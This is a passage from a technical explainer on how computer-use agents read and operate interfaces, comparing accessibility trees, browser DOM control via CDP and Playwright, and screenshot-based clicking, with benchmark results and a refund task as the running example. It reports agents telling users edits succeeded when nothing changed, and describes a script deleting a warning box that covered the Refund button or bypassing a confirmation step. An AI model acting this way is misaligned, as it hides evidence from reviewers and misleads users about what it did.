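These figures are lower bounds, because some of the undescribed images are decorative and don't need a description. They also come from phones, and the figures for desktop programs may be higher or lower. The result for input controls is worrying for a task like the refund. If the page has two unnamed text boxes, one for the amount and one for a reference number, an agent that relies on the tree has to guess which is which from their order or nearby text.

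Benchmarks may understate how much missing descriptions hinder agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked which elements people touched in AndroidControl's recordings of tasks. Among tappable graphics without text, those that people touched were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than others on the same screens. An agent tested on those tasks mostly has to find the better-labelled controls.

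The tree may omit custom-drawn content altogether. In the video editor CapCut, Liu and colleagues found that the tree covered menus, dialogs and some buttons, but an agent needed vision to work with the timeline, the preview and the handles for trimming a clip. *ScaleCUA* reports that macOS System Settings draws controls in layers with no accessibility tree, so the project used a vision program to find them. Sometimes the tree includes an element but omits its content. In a task that Wang and colleagues recorded in the image editor GIMP, the agent typed "Square" into a field, but the tree didn't show the new value. The agent took a screenshot, saw that the text was there, and pressed OK through the tree.

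To save memory, a program may load only the visible rows of a long list, a technique called virtualisation. Microsoft's *Working with Virtualized Items* says that the other rows do not exist in the tree. If the shop used a desktop program with 5,000 orders, an agent could read the whole tree, fail to find order 1042 and wrongly report that there was no such order. Windows provides a way to search the list for an item and load it, but this works only if the program supports it and the harness uses it.

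The same applies to anything behind a menu or dialog that the agent hasn't opened. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent for three weeks in their everyday work on Windows. The agent received both the tree and a screenshot, and it acted through UI Automation. With GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, it completed 52.5% of 1,258 commands. In 128 of the 597 failed attempts, it didn't find a control that it could reach only by taking another step first. For example, when one participant wanted custom margins in Word, the agent reported that no such option existed. In 147 attempts, it tried something that the current screen didn't support, such as pressing a control that didn't exist.

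Elements often share a name. A list of twenty orders may have twenty buttons named "Refund", and the model can tell them apart only if the text it receives shows each button's order. Identifying elements by position is also unreliable. Apple's scripting tools identify an element by its place in the hierarchy, as in Apple's example "button X of window Y of process Z". If a new order arrives at the top of the list, the third button may refund a different order from the one the agent intended.

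Finally, trees differ between platforms. Windows, macOS, Android and web browsers use different APIs, and Wang and colleagues had to write separate software for Linux, macOS and Windows to offer agents the same commands on each. Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents*, propose an MCP server that would translate all these trees into one format based on ARIA. They have not built it, and they acknowledge that it would not fill in missing labels or speed up a slow accessibility API.

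### Tactile

Liu and colleagues designed Tactile around these gaps. It is a set of MCP tools that an existing agent can call, and it works best on macOS. It tries three sources of information in order:

1. It uses the accessibility tree where the application provides good data, and presses buttons natively if it can.
2. If an element is missing or has no useful name, it uses optical character recognition (OCR) to find visible text in a picture of the screen, and clicks on the middle of that text.
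3. For icons without text, canvases and other content that neither method covers, it falls back on the model's own reading of the screenshot.

Tactile can also combine sources. If OCR finds the word "Refund" where the tree lists a button, Tactile treats this as further evidence that it has the right button. Tactile gives the model a short, ranked list of possible targets, each labelled with its source, and stores the full observation separately for debugging. As with other kinds of pruning, the list may leave out an element that seems unimportant now but matters later. OCR also makes errors, especially with faint text, unusual fonts and overlapping windows.

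Liu and colleagues tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks in the style of macOSWorld, a benchmark of Mac desktop work. Codex had up to 100 steps per task.

| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Good accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Poor accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |

The gain was larger where the accessibility data were good, as expected from the design. But the groups were small. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 150 tasks, 36 of them in the group with poor data. If so, the improvement in that group came from just two tasks. Liu and colleagues give no estimates of uncertainty. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the tree, because Tactile adds OCR and instructs the agent to check the result after each action, and either could help on its own.

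They also compared four agents on 96 tasks:

| Agent | Without Tactile | With Tactile available (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| OpenCode | 33.3% | 40.6% |
| Goose | 41.7% | 43.8% |

The right-hand column is an upper bound because Liu and colleagues ran each agent in three settings, one without Tactile and two with it, and counted a task as completed if any of the three runs succeeded. The score could therefore never fall below the one without Tactile, even if Tactile made the agent fail at tasks it would otherwise have completed. Extra attempts also raise the score by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task and Tactile makes no difference, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. A real agent would have to decide in advance whether to use Tactile, and it would sometimes choose wrongly.

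## The DOM and browser-debugging protocols

In a browser, an agent can also work with the DOM itself. The browser builds this tree from the page's HTML when the page opens, and the page's scripts can then add, change or remove elements. The HTML file for the shop's order list might contain only an empty table that a script fills later. Order 1042 would be in the DOM but not in the file, so the harness would have to get the order from the running browser.

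### Connecting to the browser

The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) carries messages between Chrome and its built-in developer tools, and other programs can use it too. A program sends commands as JSON, and the browser replies and can also report events, such as the start of a download. CDP sorts its commands into domains, including DOM for page structure, Input for the mouse and keyboard, and Runtime for JavaScript. According to Chrome for Developers' *Chrome DevTools Protocol*, the latest version can change at any time, and the stable version contains only part of it. An agent that depends on the newest commands may therefore stop working after a browser update.

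CDP works only in Chrome and browsers built on the same engine. WebDriver BiDi is a proposed standard for all browsers, with its own commands for input, scripts, network traffic and storage. W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026) was still a working draft in June. The testing tool Selenium supports CDP only as a stopgap until BiDi is ready, according to Selenium's *BiDirectional API (W3C compliant)*. But in November 2026, *WebDriver Bidi Protocol*, from the documentation of the testing tool WebdriverIO, still warned that browsers might not support BiDi.

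Many developers use neither protocol directly. Playwright, a Microsoft library for testing websites, offers simple commands such as `click` and translates them into protocol messages.

### The refund click

With Playwright, a harness could issue the refund in three lines:

```js
await page.getByLabel('Amount').fill('40');
await page.getByRole('button', { name: 'Refund' }).click();
await page.getByText('Refund issued').waitFor();
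```

The second line involves several steps:

1. Playwright searches the page for a button named "Refund". It must find exactly one. If there are twenty, it returns an error instead of clicking the first.
2. It waits until the button is ready. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* defines four conditions. The button must be visible, meaning that it has a size and no style that hides it. It must be stable, with the same position and size for two consecutive animation frames. It must be enabled. And no other element may cover the point where the click will land.
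3. It scrolls the button into view if necessary. If the page replaces the button during these checks, Playwright tries again, as Playwright's *Actions* explains.
4. It sends a mouse press and a mouse release to the browser.

In CDP, the mouse press looks roughly like this:

```json
{ "id": 7, "method": "Input.dispatchMouseEvent",
  "params": { "type": "mousePressed", "x": 412, "y": 305,
              "button": "left", "clickCount": 1 } }
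```

The protocol definition from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has no field for specifying which element to click. When an agent picks an element from the DOM, the click is therefore still sent to a pixel position, as it is with a vision-based click. But the software calculates that position from the element itself, so the model can't misjudge it.

The third line of the program waits for the page to settle. "Settled" is hard to define because the browser may have finished loading the page while the shop's server is still processing the refund. Waiting for a message that appears only after a successful refund is safer than waiting a fixed time.

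Playwright's checks vary by action. Before filling in a field, it checks that the field is visible, enabled and editable, but not whether another element covers it. An agent could type a refund amount of 40 into a form behind a warning dialog and discover the dialog only when it tries to click Refund. Playwright does check for covering elements before a click, but developers can skip that check by forcing the click.

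### Why some developers left Playwright

Browser Use, a company that makes an open-source browser agent, announced in *We switched from Playwright to CDP* (2025) that it had stopped using Playwright entirely. Sweeting's *Closer to the Metal* gives the company's reasons. In Python, Playwright passes every command through a separate relay program, which caused a noticeable delay because Browser Use's agent makes thousands of small checks on a page's elements. The relay, the browser and the Python program could also get out of sync. After some tab crashes, the relay waited indefinitely for the browser while the browser waited for a command from the Python program, and the only remedy was to kill the relay and reconnect.

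Browserbase, which makes an agent toolkit called Stagehand, writes in *Why we’re graduating from Playwright* that Playwright's checks before each click are good for testing but add delay that automation doesn't always need. Playwright also didn't give Stagehand a unique identifier for each frame (a page embedded inside another page), and users reported that memory use grew in long sessions.

Neither post gives error rates, so they are better evidence that Playwright has problems than that leaving it improves reliability. The switch also creates work, because Browser Use now has to handle every kind of Chrome tab crash itself. Sweeting counts at least ten, about half of which Playwright handled well. For refunds, saving a fraction of a second would not justify dropping the checks.

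### Reading, input and script

A single CDP connection usually lets a program read the page's structure, send mouse and keyboard input, and run JavaScript in the page. Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Protocol Contribution Guidelines* describe programs that use the protocol as typically trusted, because they can open any site and access its data. Chrome places extra restrictions on browser extensions that use CDP, but not on other programs.

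Reading the page's structure doesn't change the page. Mouse and keyboard input can change a great deal, but it goes through the same buttons and forms an employee would use, including any confirmation step. A script can read or rewrite any part of the page, press a button, call the shop's own JavaScript functions, or send a request straight to the shop's server under the employee's login. The CDP command for running scripts, `Runtime.evaluate`, accepts any JavaScript expression. Chromium's definition includes an option to treat the code as if the user had started it. By default, the command also bypasses a protection that some sites use to stop pages from running text as code.

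Scripts are also the hardest actions to interpret afterwards. Suppose the log of a refund contains one of these two lines:

```js
document.querySelector('#order-1042 .refund').click()
app.orders.get(1042).settle({ amount: 40, notify: false })
```

A reviewer can guess what the first one did. To understand the second, the reviewer would have to find out what `settle` did in the version of the page running that day, including whether it skipped the confirmation. A script can also change the evidence. For example, an agent might find a box covering the Refund button and delete the box from the page. If the box warned that somebody had already refunded the order, later screenshots would not show the warning.

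A reviewer can learn little from the command name `Runtime.evaluate`, because programs also use it to run harmless scripts. According to Chromium's *Run JavaScript Code*, ChromeDriver, which connects WebDriver tools to Chrome, sends all its JavaScript through this command, including code that finds elements or checks whether a page has loaded. The reviewer therefore has to read the code to know whether it inspects the page or issues a refund.

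Even so, some developers give agents this power deliberately. Nous Research's Hermes agent has one tool for running Python code that controls the browser and another for sending any CDP command, including commands that handle cookies and network traffic. Browser Use's *The bitter lesson of agent harnesses* argues that developers should delete their ready-made helper functions and let the model write what it needs. In one of its examples, an agent hit a limit, read the error message and switched to uploading in chunks. Browserbase's *What is a browser agent harness* accepts this approach for one agent working out how to do one task in a sandbox, but argues that it doesn't solve the main problems of production use. Browserbase's position seems better suited to refunds, since the steps are known in advance and improvising could cost money.

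### Raw HTML, a filtered DOM or a snapshot

The harness also controls how much of the page the model receives. Sending raw HTML is simplest, but most of it concerns layout and styling. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a paper by the founder of a company that sells a browser agent, gives the example of a text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines in an accessibility snapshot. An accessibility snapshot is a text version of the accessibility tree at one moment. The saving in tokens could be larger or smaller than these line counts suggest.

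A filtered DOM lies between the two. The harness starts with every element and keeps those that seem useful, so the refund form might become:

```
[11] <input type="text" name="amount">
[12] <button> Refund
[13] <div> Add note
```

Browser Use's software decides which elements to keep by checking such things as an element's position, its opacity, what the browser has drawn on top of it, and whether a script responds to clicks on it. The last check helps with carelessly built pages. If the developers built "Add note" as a plain `<div>` with a click script, an accessibility snapshot might present it as ordinary text, but a filtered DOM can show that it works as a button. Filtering the DOM this way takes more processing.

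A snapshot of a complicated page is still long, typically 10,000 tokens according to Vardanyan. At that size, an agent that kept every snapshot through 20 actions would accumulate 200,000 tokens. Vardanyan's agent keeps only the latest snapshot and a short summary of earlier steps. In one comparison, its input levelled off at about 12,600 tokens, while that of a version that kept the full history passed 43,000 after 15 actions.

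Like LineRetriever, the agent uses a small model to pick out the relevant parts of each snapshot. On one long task, this cut the main model's input from 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000. The agent made 34% more tool calls, partly because it sometimes had to request parts the small model had removed, but the total cost still fell by 57%. The small model is instructed to cut repetitive lists to their first five items, which could easily remove order 1042 from a list of orders. The software marks each gap, so the main model can at least detect that something is missing and request it.

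An agent that can run scripts can instead extract only the row for order 1042, without loading the rest of the page into the prompt. This may explain part of the result in Browser Use's *browser-harness 0.1.14*, the documentation for a tool that gives the model direct access to CDP. In the company's own test with OpenAI's Codex, the tool used a median of 2.1 million input tokens, compared with 3.3 to 6.7 million for rival browser tools. Its success rate was not clearly different from that of Chrome DevTools MCP, one of those rivals. The estimated gap was 0.6 points in Browser Use's favour, with a range from 5.6 points worse to 6.6 points better. The evidence for scripts is therefore mostly about token use, and a shop would have to weigh that saving against a log full of code.

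### Where DOM control fails

A program often finds an element with a selector, a pattern written in CSS (the language that styles web pages) or XPath (which describes a path through the tree). The selector `#main > div:nth-child(3) > button` means the button inside the third block of the main section. If the shop's developers add a banner above that block, the selector may find nothing or, worse, a different button. Playwright's *Other locators* recommends visible text or an accessible role instead, because these usually stay the same after a redesign. Selectors based on visual layout are especially fragile, since moving an element by one pixel can change which element matches. An agent that rereads the page before every action is less likely to fail after a redesign than one that replays saved selectors.

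Frames cause trouble because each one has its own document. If the refund form comes from a payment company and sits in a frame on the shop's page, a search of the main document won't find its Refund button. The numbers that CDP assigns to elements can also repeat between frames, so Browser Use stores the frame and the browser connection along with each element's number. Browserbase's *Taming iframes* describes how Stagehand instead splits a path wherever it enters a frame and continues the search inside. A mouse click sent to a pixel position avoids the problem, because the browser delivers it to whatever is at that position. Browser Use relied on this for Microsoft's Azure admin site, which places its panels inside frames.

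Shadow DOM lets developers seal off the inside of a component, such as a custom date picker, from the rest of the page. Playwright's CSS selectors can find elements inside an "open" shadow tree, but its XPath selectors can't. If the tree is "closed", ordinary page scripts can't access it. CDP still can, according to the *Shadow DOM* documentation for Pydoll, another automation library, because it reads the browser's internal copy of the page.

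Vardanyan points out that selectors can't reach content drawn on a canvas, which is how Google Sheets, Figma and Canva display most of their interfaces. Native browser dialogs are also outside the DOM. If the shop's page opens a dialog that reads "Refund $40?", a script waiting for a result may not return until something closes the dialog. Hermes has a separate tool for answering such dialogs.

Some pages ignore events that a script creates, which their code can detect because the browser labels such events as untrusted. Other pages respond to a mouse press or movement but not to a `click` event alone. *LabOSBench* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated scientific instruments, used script-style events where possible and real mouse events for controls built in JavaScript. It did not measure how often script-style events fail.

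This problem is more dangerous with text fields. Many pages keep their own copy of a field's value and update it only when an input event occurs. Suppose the amount field starts at the order's full price of $400. A script changes the text to 40 without triggering the event and then presses Refund. The screen shows $40, but the page may send $400. Playwright's `fill` command triggers the event, and Playwright can also type one key at a time for pages that need it.

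Finally, the DOM's hidden elements can mislead an agent. A page might have a hidden Refund button left over from a closed dialog, followed by the visible one. Playwright would report two matches for `button`, but the common JavaScript function `querySelector` would return only the first, which is hidden. Playwright can also mislead an agent, because it counts a completely transparent element as visible. Hiding a control is also a weak safeguard. If the shop hides the Refund button from junior staff, a script can still press it, and the refund will go through unless the server checks who is asking.

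## Screenshots with mouse and keyboard control

A hidden Refund button can't mislead an agent that works only from screenshots, because the screenshot doesn't show it. But a screenshot doesn't list the controls either, so the model has to find a button in the picture and estimate its position. The harness then has to turn that position into a click on the real screen.

### One click, step by step

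Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for operating a computer this way with the company's Claude models, lists 17 actions, among them `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type`, `scroll` and `wait`. Pressing the Refund button involves these steps:

1. The harness captures the whole screen.
2. If the picture is larger than the model accepts, the harness shrinks it.
3. The model reads the picture along with the request and the history of the task. Claude models process an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one token.
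4. The model replies with an action and a position, such as `left_click` at `[910, 455]`. These numbers count pixels from the top left corner of the picture the model received.
5. The harness converts the position back to screen pixels.
6. The harness sends the operating system a mouse press and release at that point.
7. The harness takes another screenshot, and the model looks for the effect of the click.

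After step 6, the harness may return only "OK" to the model. That confirms that the harness sent the click, but the click may have hit the wrong button or nothing. The model can find this out only from the next screenshot. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests telling the model to take a screenshot after every step and judge the result before going on.

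### Scaling errors

Suppose the screen is 1920 pixels wide and 1080 high, and the Refund button is 120 pixels wide and 40 high, with its centre at (1200, 600). Some Claude models accept at most 1,568 patches per image. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the largest version of this screenshot that fits is 1456 by 819 pixels. In the smaller picture, the centre of the button is at

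$$\left(1200 \times \frac{1456}{1920},\ 600 \times \frac{819}{1080}\right) = (910, 455).$$

If the model returns exactly that point, the harness divides by the same fractions and clicks at (1200, 600). Mistakes in the conversion move the click:

| What the harness does | Where it clicks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Converts correctly | (1200, 600) | Hits the middle of the button |
| Forgets to convert | (910, 455) | Misses by a wide margin |
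| Assumes the picture was 1568 by 882 | (1114, 557) | Lands 26 pixels left of the button and 23 above it |
| Uses a height of 840 instead of 819 | (1200, 585) | Hits the button near its top edge |

A programmer could easily make the mistake of assuming 1568 by 882, because the same models also limit the longer side to 1,568 pixels. Checking only that limit won't reveal that a picture of this size needs 1,792 patches. The height of 840 is due to padding, which Claude adds at the bottom and right of each picture to make each side a multiple of 28 pixels. In this example, the padding error shifts the click by only 15 pixels, so it still hits the Refund button, but it would miss a 16-pixel checkbox.

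All these errors grow with distance from the top left corner. A developer who tests the harness on a menu near that corner may find nothing wrong, and the agent will then miss the Refund button further down. Macs with Retina displays need another correction, because a screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for clicks has units. Without it, every click lands twice as far from the corner as it should.

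Newer Claude models accept up to 4,784 patches, so a 1920 by 1080 screenshot fits without shrinking. Anthropic's current tool also rejects oversized screenshots instead of silently shrinking them. A harness for a 4K screen still has to shrink the screenshot and convert the coordinates back to the screen's resolution.

### Grounding

Correct scaling helps only if the model picks the right point. In October 2024, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the ability to reliably give the coordinates of something in a screenshot. The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do this.

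One way developers got around this was Set-of-Marks, a method that *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes. The harness draws a numbered mark on each control in the screenshot, the model answers with a number, such as 12 for Refund, and the harness looks up that control's position. But the harness has to find the controls first, using the accessibility tree, the DOM or a separate vision program, and any control it misses gets no number. On a crowded screen, the marks may also cover text that the model needs.

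Other agents divide the work between two models. In Agent S2 and GTA1, two open-source agents, a large model decides what to click and describes it, and a smaller model trained for grounding turns the description into coordinates.

ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding alone. The model receives a high-resolution screenshot and a description of a target, and has to point to the target. Li, Meng and colleagues' *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025) lists 1,581 targets (604 icons and 977 text) from three operating systems and 23 applications, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and Excel. When the benchmark appeared, the best model found 18.9% of the targets. The highest score on LLM Reference's *ScreenSpot-Pro* page is 78.5%, which the AI company H Company reported in November 2025 for a model that takes three steps to locate each target. That page covers only eight models and the score is a year old, so the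 best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

An agent that hit 78.5% of its targets, with independent errors, would make ten correct clicks in a row only about 9% of the time. But a Refund button on a web page is much easier to find than a small icon in a design program, and an agent can often see that it missed and try again. The benchmark also counts every miss equally, even though clicking the next customer's Refund button would lose the shop money and clicking blank space would only waste a few seconds.

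### Typical errors

Small targets are the most obvious problem. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K screen, which shrinks to about 5 pixels when the harness reduces the screenshot to 1280 by 720. Anthropic finds that clicks on ordinary buttons and text fields are reliable at suitable resolutions, but not clicks on tiny checkboxes, toggles and dropdown arrows. It can help to enlarge the page, use the keyboard, or use a `zoom` action that shows the model one region at full resolution. In Anthropic's tests, splitting the screenshot into tiles or drawing a coordinate grid over it gave no consistent benefit.

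Zooming in may not help when targets look alike, such as the Refund buttons in a list of orders. The model has to follow the row from the order number to its button, and if it clicks one row too high or too low, it refunds the wrong customer.

A screenshot also leaves out everything below the visible part of the page. If order 1042 is further down, the agent has to scroll. Anthropic warns that scrolling has no effect in some applications and that the agent should then try the Page Down key. An open dropdown menu can be missing too, because the operating system draws some menus outside the web page and a harness may capture only the page. According to Anthropic, the model then appears to be failing the task, when the actual problem is that it can't see the menu.

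Typing causes a different kind of error, because the `type` action has no target. The text goes wherever the keyboard focus is. If the agent clicks just outside the amount field while the cursor is still in the search box, it types "40" into the search box. The agent can also enter the wrong amount in the right field. If the field already contains a 0 and the cursor is in front of it, typing 40 gives 400.

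Anthropic tells developers to stop a batch of actions at the first failure, but this doesn't prevent such errors, because a click on an empty part of the page isn't reported as a failure. If the batch ended with Enter, the harness would submit the form before the model saw another screenshot.

The model can also misread the screen. An accessibility tree or a tool call gives it the exact characters "1042" and "$40.00", but it has to recognise them in a screenshot, where small or blurred digits are easy to confuse. Zooming in helps if the model detects that a number is illegible, but if it misreads 1042 as 1024 with high confidence, nothing prompts it to zoom. Anthropic advises against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that require perfect precision, which arguably include refunds.

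Finally, an agent may repeat an action that didn't work. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 50 OSWorld tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. At low effort, the model repeatedly tried to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of the command for typing. Raising the effort from low to medium cut the average number of steps from 56 to 32.5 and the average time from 492 to 268 seconds, even though the model wrote more than twice as much text. Its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. The same change didn't help a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 91.6% at both levels but took about twice as long at medium.

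### Extra steps and delay

Abhyankar and colleagues measured how Agent S2 and GTA1 spent their time on 39 OSWorld tasks. The agents were slow. One took 12 minutes to set two paragraphs to double spacing, which the researchers estimate should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds.

Taking screenshots and carrying out actions accounted for about 1% of GTA1's time and 3% of Agent S2's. Grounding took another 2% and 4%. Almost all the rest was spent on calls to large models, which the agents used to plan each step and then either compare several candidate plans or check the result. These calls became slower as a task went on because each prompt contained the screenshots and notes from earlier steps. A late step could take three times as long as an early one.

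Poor grounding caused 23% of GTA1's errors. It also added to the delay by causing extra steps, as many as 30 on a single task.

Abhyankar and colleagues wrote out the shortest sequence of actions they could find for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks and compared these sequences with public recordings of 16 agents. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The most successful agent completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored only 15.6% on a measure that gives less credit for runs with wasted steps.

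*UI-CUBE* (2025), a benchmark aimed at business use, found smaller ratios when it compared agents' steps with those people actually took. Agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. These ratios are probably smaller partly because people don't take the shortest route either.

The latest agents are much faster. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, using only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, took about 90 seconds per task and scored 90.8%, counting partial credit. The two studies used different tasks and machines, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from tens of minutes to 90 seconds.

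A faster agent is harder to stop in time. A person supervising a 12-minute run has plenty of chances to intervene before the final click, but few in a 90-second run unless the harness pauses for approval.

### Recovering from mistakes

An agent that opens the wrong order can correct its course from there, or it can go back to where it was and try again. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested how well agents go back. The test had four stages:

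1. The researchers recorded an agent completing a task, replayed its exact actions three times, and kept the recording only if every replay succeeded.
2. They replayed the recording up to a chosen point and had the same model make a deliberate mistake there, usually one step long in the short version of the test and up to five in the long one.
3. They gave the agent a limited number of steps, at most ten, to recover.
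4. They replayed the rest of the recorded actions. The recovery counted if the task then succeeded and the recovered screen closely matched the original.

Replaying the remaining actions can reveal changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered setting in a hidden file.

With only the original task to guide them, agents seldom restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had limited success. When Bang and colleagues asked the agents to return to the earlier state and showed them a picture of it, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average, with the general-purpose models gaining the most. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a specialist model's ability to go back.

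The very low rates without instructions probably understate how well agents correct their mistakes. An agent issuing a refund has no reason to restore an earlier screen exactly. If it types 400 by mistake, it can change the amount to 40 and continue. The test could count this correction as a failure because the recorded actions no longer fit the page.

Bang and colleagues also measured whether recovery helps agents finish more tasks. They added a program that looks for mistakes during a run and tells the agent to go back to an earlier step.

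| Model | OSWorld tasks completed, no recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

Performance fell for the two models that were worse at recovery, which fits the explanation that a botched recovery leaves the agent worse off. In one case, an agent continued as though a font menu were still open when a terminal window was covering it. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and the changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

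There is better evidence that going back would help if it worked reliably. For 83 tasks that EvoCUA had failed, Bang and colleagues restored the computer themselves to a point before the failure. With the same number of further attempts, the agent completed more tasks from that point than from the beginning. In the shop, however, going back to the previous page doesn't return the $400 once the server has sent it to the customer.

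### The rise in scores

In 2024, *OSWorld* tested agents with several kinds of observation, including plain screenshots and screenshots with numbered marks. The best agent using any of these completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people.

Single models have improved since then, according to Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results, last updated on August 7, 2026. None of the models in this table used the accessibility tree or acted by writing code, and each could take up to 100 steps per task.

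| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The 2024 figures come from the original version of the benchmark, so they are only roughly comparable, but the improvement is far too large to come from the repairs to the scoring scripts. Small gaps between the leaders matter less. The official 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 comes from a single run, and a table in R&D World (2026) gives 85.0% as Anthropic's own figure. Steel.dev lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. The top entry on the official board, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, reached 90.2%, but it could also write code.

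The newer results come mostly from OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take an average of about 318 tool calls, up from about 30. Aggarwal and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 52 of these tasks using screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It reached a partial score of 76.9% and took about 21 minutes per task. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9%, but the model earned full credit on only 41.7% of tasks. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading for that run.

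## Outdated observations and actions that silently fail

An agent can read the page correctly, choose the right button and still get the refund wrong. The computer may change after the agent looks at it, so the agent acts on a stale observation. Or the harness may deliver an action that doesn't have the intended effect. Both faults occur with every interface.

### The gap between observing and acting

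A model needs time to choose an action, and the screen can change before it acts. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action on ten OSWorld tasks. In that time, a new order could push the shop's list down, and a click meant for order 1042 would refund a different customer. Tool calls have the same problem. If the agent reads that order 1042 has no refunds, and a colleague refunds the $40 before the agent calls `create_refund`, the customer may be paid twice.

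*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) distinguishes two timing errors. A stale action was valid on the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when the harness carries it out. A premature observation shows the computer before it has finished responding to the previous action, for example with a page half loaded. Most harnesses try to prevent premature observations by waiting a fixed time after each action, but there is no standard length. The waits in OSWorld's official agent scripts range from 0 to 10 seconds. On 100 OSWorld tasks with ordinary fixed waits, Su and colleagues estimated that 17.4% of steps had a stale action and 9.6% had a premature observation.

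Their remedy, NightWatch, is a small model that monitors the screen while the agent works. It can cancel the agent's reasoning when something important appears, discard an action if its target has gone, and end a wait once the screen stops changing. In a colour-matching game, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have hit an orange square.

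NightWatch cut stale actions on the OSWorld tasks to 8.3% of steps and premature observations to 2.6%. But the success rate rose only from 66.3% to 68.0%, which is within the variation between runs, so many of the stale actions were probably harmless. Su and colleagues estimated the number of stale actions from changes on the screen, many of which don't affect the next click. NightWatch discarded only about three actions per hundred tasks, so most of the reduction in stale actions must have come from better-timed observations.

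On web pages that keep changing by themselves, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, again about as much as results vary between runs. A simpler check, which compares the screen around the target just before each click, scored 33.3%, worse than no check. It couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong. NightWatch can't help if the screen changes faster than the model can choose an action, because every action is then out of date.

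### Input sent, interface changed, outcome reached

After an action, a harness can make three different claims:

1. It sent the input. For the refund, it delivered a press to the Refund button.
2. The interface changed. The form closed, or a message appeared.
3. The computer reached the outcome the task required. The shop's records show one $40 refund against order 1042.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A click can land on a disabled button, and a form can close even though the server then rejects the refund. The interfaces offer different evidence for each claim:

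| Interface | Input sent | Interface changed | Outcome reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| API or tool call | The server replies | Often nothing, since the call bypasses the screen | The reply lists what changed, or a second call reads the record |
| Accessibility tree | The operating system reports that it operated the control | The tree differs from the one before the action | The agent reloads the order and reads its refunds |
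| DOM | The browser accepts the command | Elements change, or an expected message appears | The agent reloads the order and reads its refunds |
| Screenshots | The harness reports that it sent the click | The next screenshot looks different | The agent reloads the order and reads its refunds |

A "Refund issued" message is good evidence of the outcome only if the page waits for the server before showing it.

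The word "success" in a tool's reply can refer to any of the three. Fan and colleagues' small model failed in all 23 of its attempts at a pattern-based find-and-replace, and they explain how such a failure can go unnoticed. The model asks a tool to replace every piece of text that matches a pattern, but the pattern matches nothing. The tool runs without an error and returns `success: true`. This means only that the program ran, but the model may conclude that it has edited the document and tell the user so. If the tool returned the number of replacements, a zero would reveal the failure.

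Fan and colleagues also tested a way to save tokens that makes this failure harder to detect. After each tool call that ran without an error, the harness replaced the next screenshot with a short text note. The average score fell from 34.5% to 32.3%, a difference that could be due to chance, so the screenshot usually added little. When a find-and-replace changed nothing, however, the screenshot was the only evidence of the failure.

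Even when the agent can see that nothing happened, it may not know why. Liu and colleagues list possible causes of a failed step, including a stale observation, the wrong target, a coordinate error, keyboard focus in the wrong place and an application that didn't respond. The right response depends on the cause. Clicking again makes sense after a miss, but not if the server was only slow.

### The guards in Hybrid Computer Use

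Microsoft's Hybrid Computer Use checks accessibility references before each action and also guards clicks at coordinates. Such checks matter more when an agent combines interfaces. For example, it may press a button through the accessibility tree and open a dialog that covers the coordinates it took from an earlier screenshot.

Wang and colleagues describe the procedure for a batch of actions:

1. The software takes the next action in the batch.
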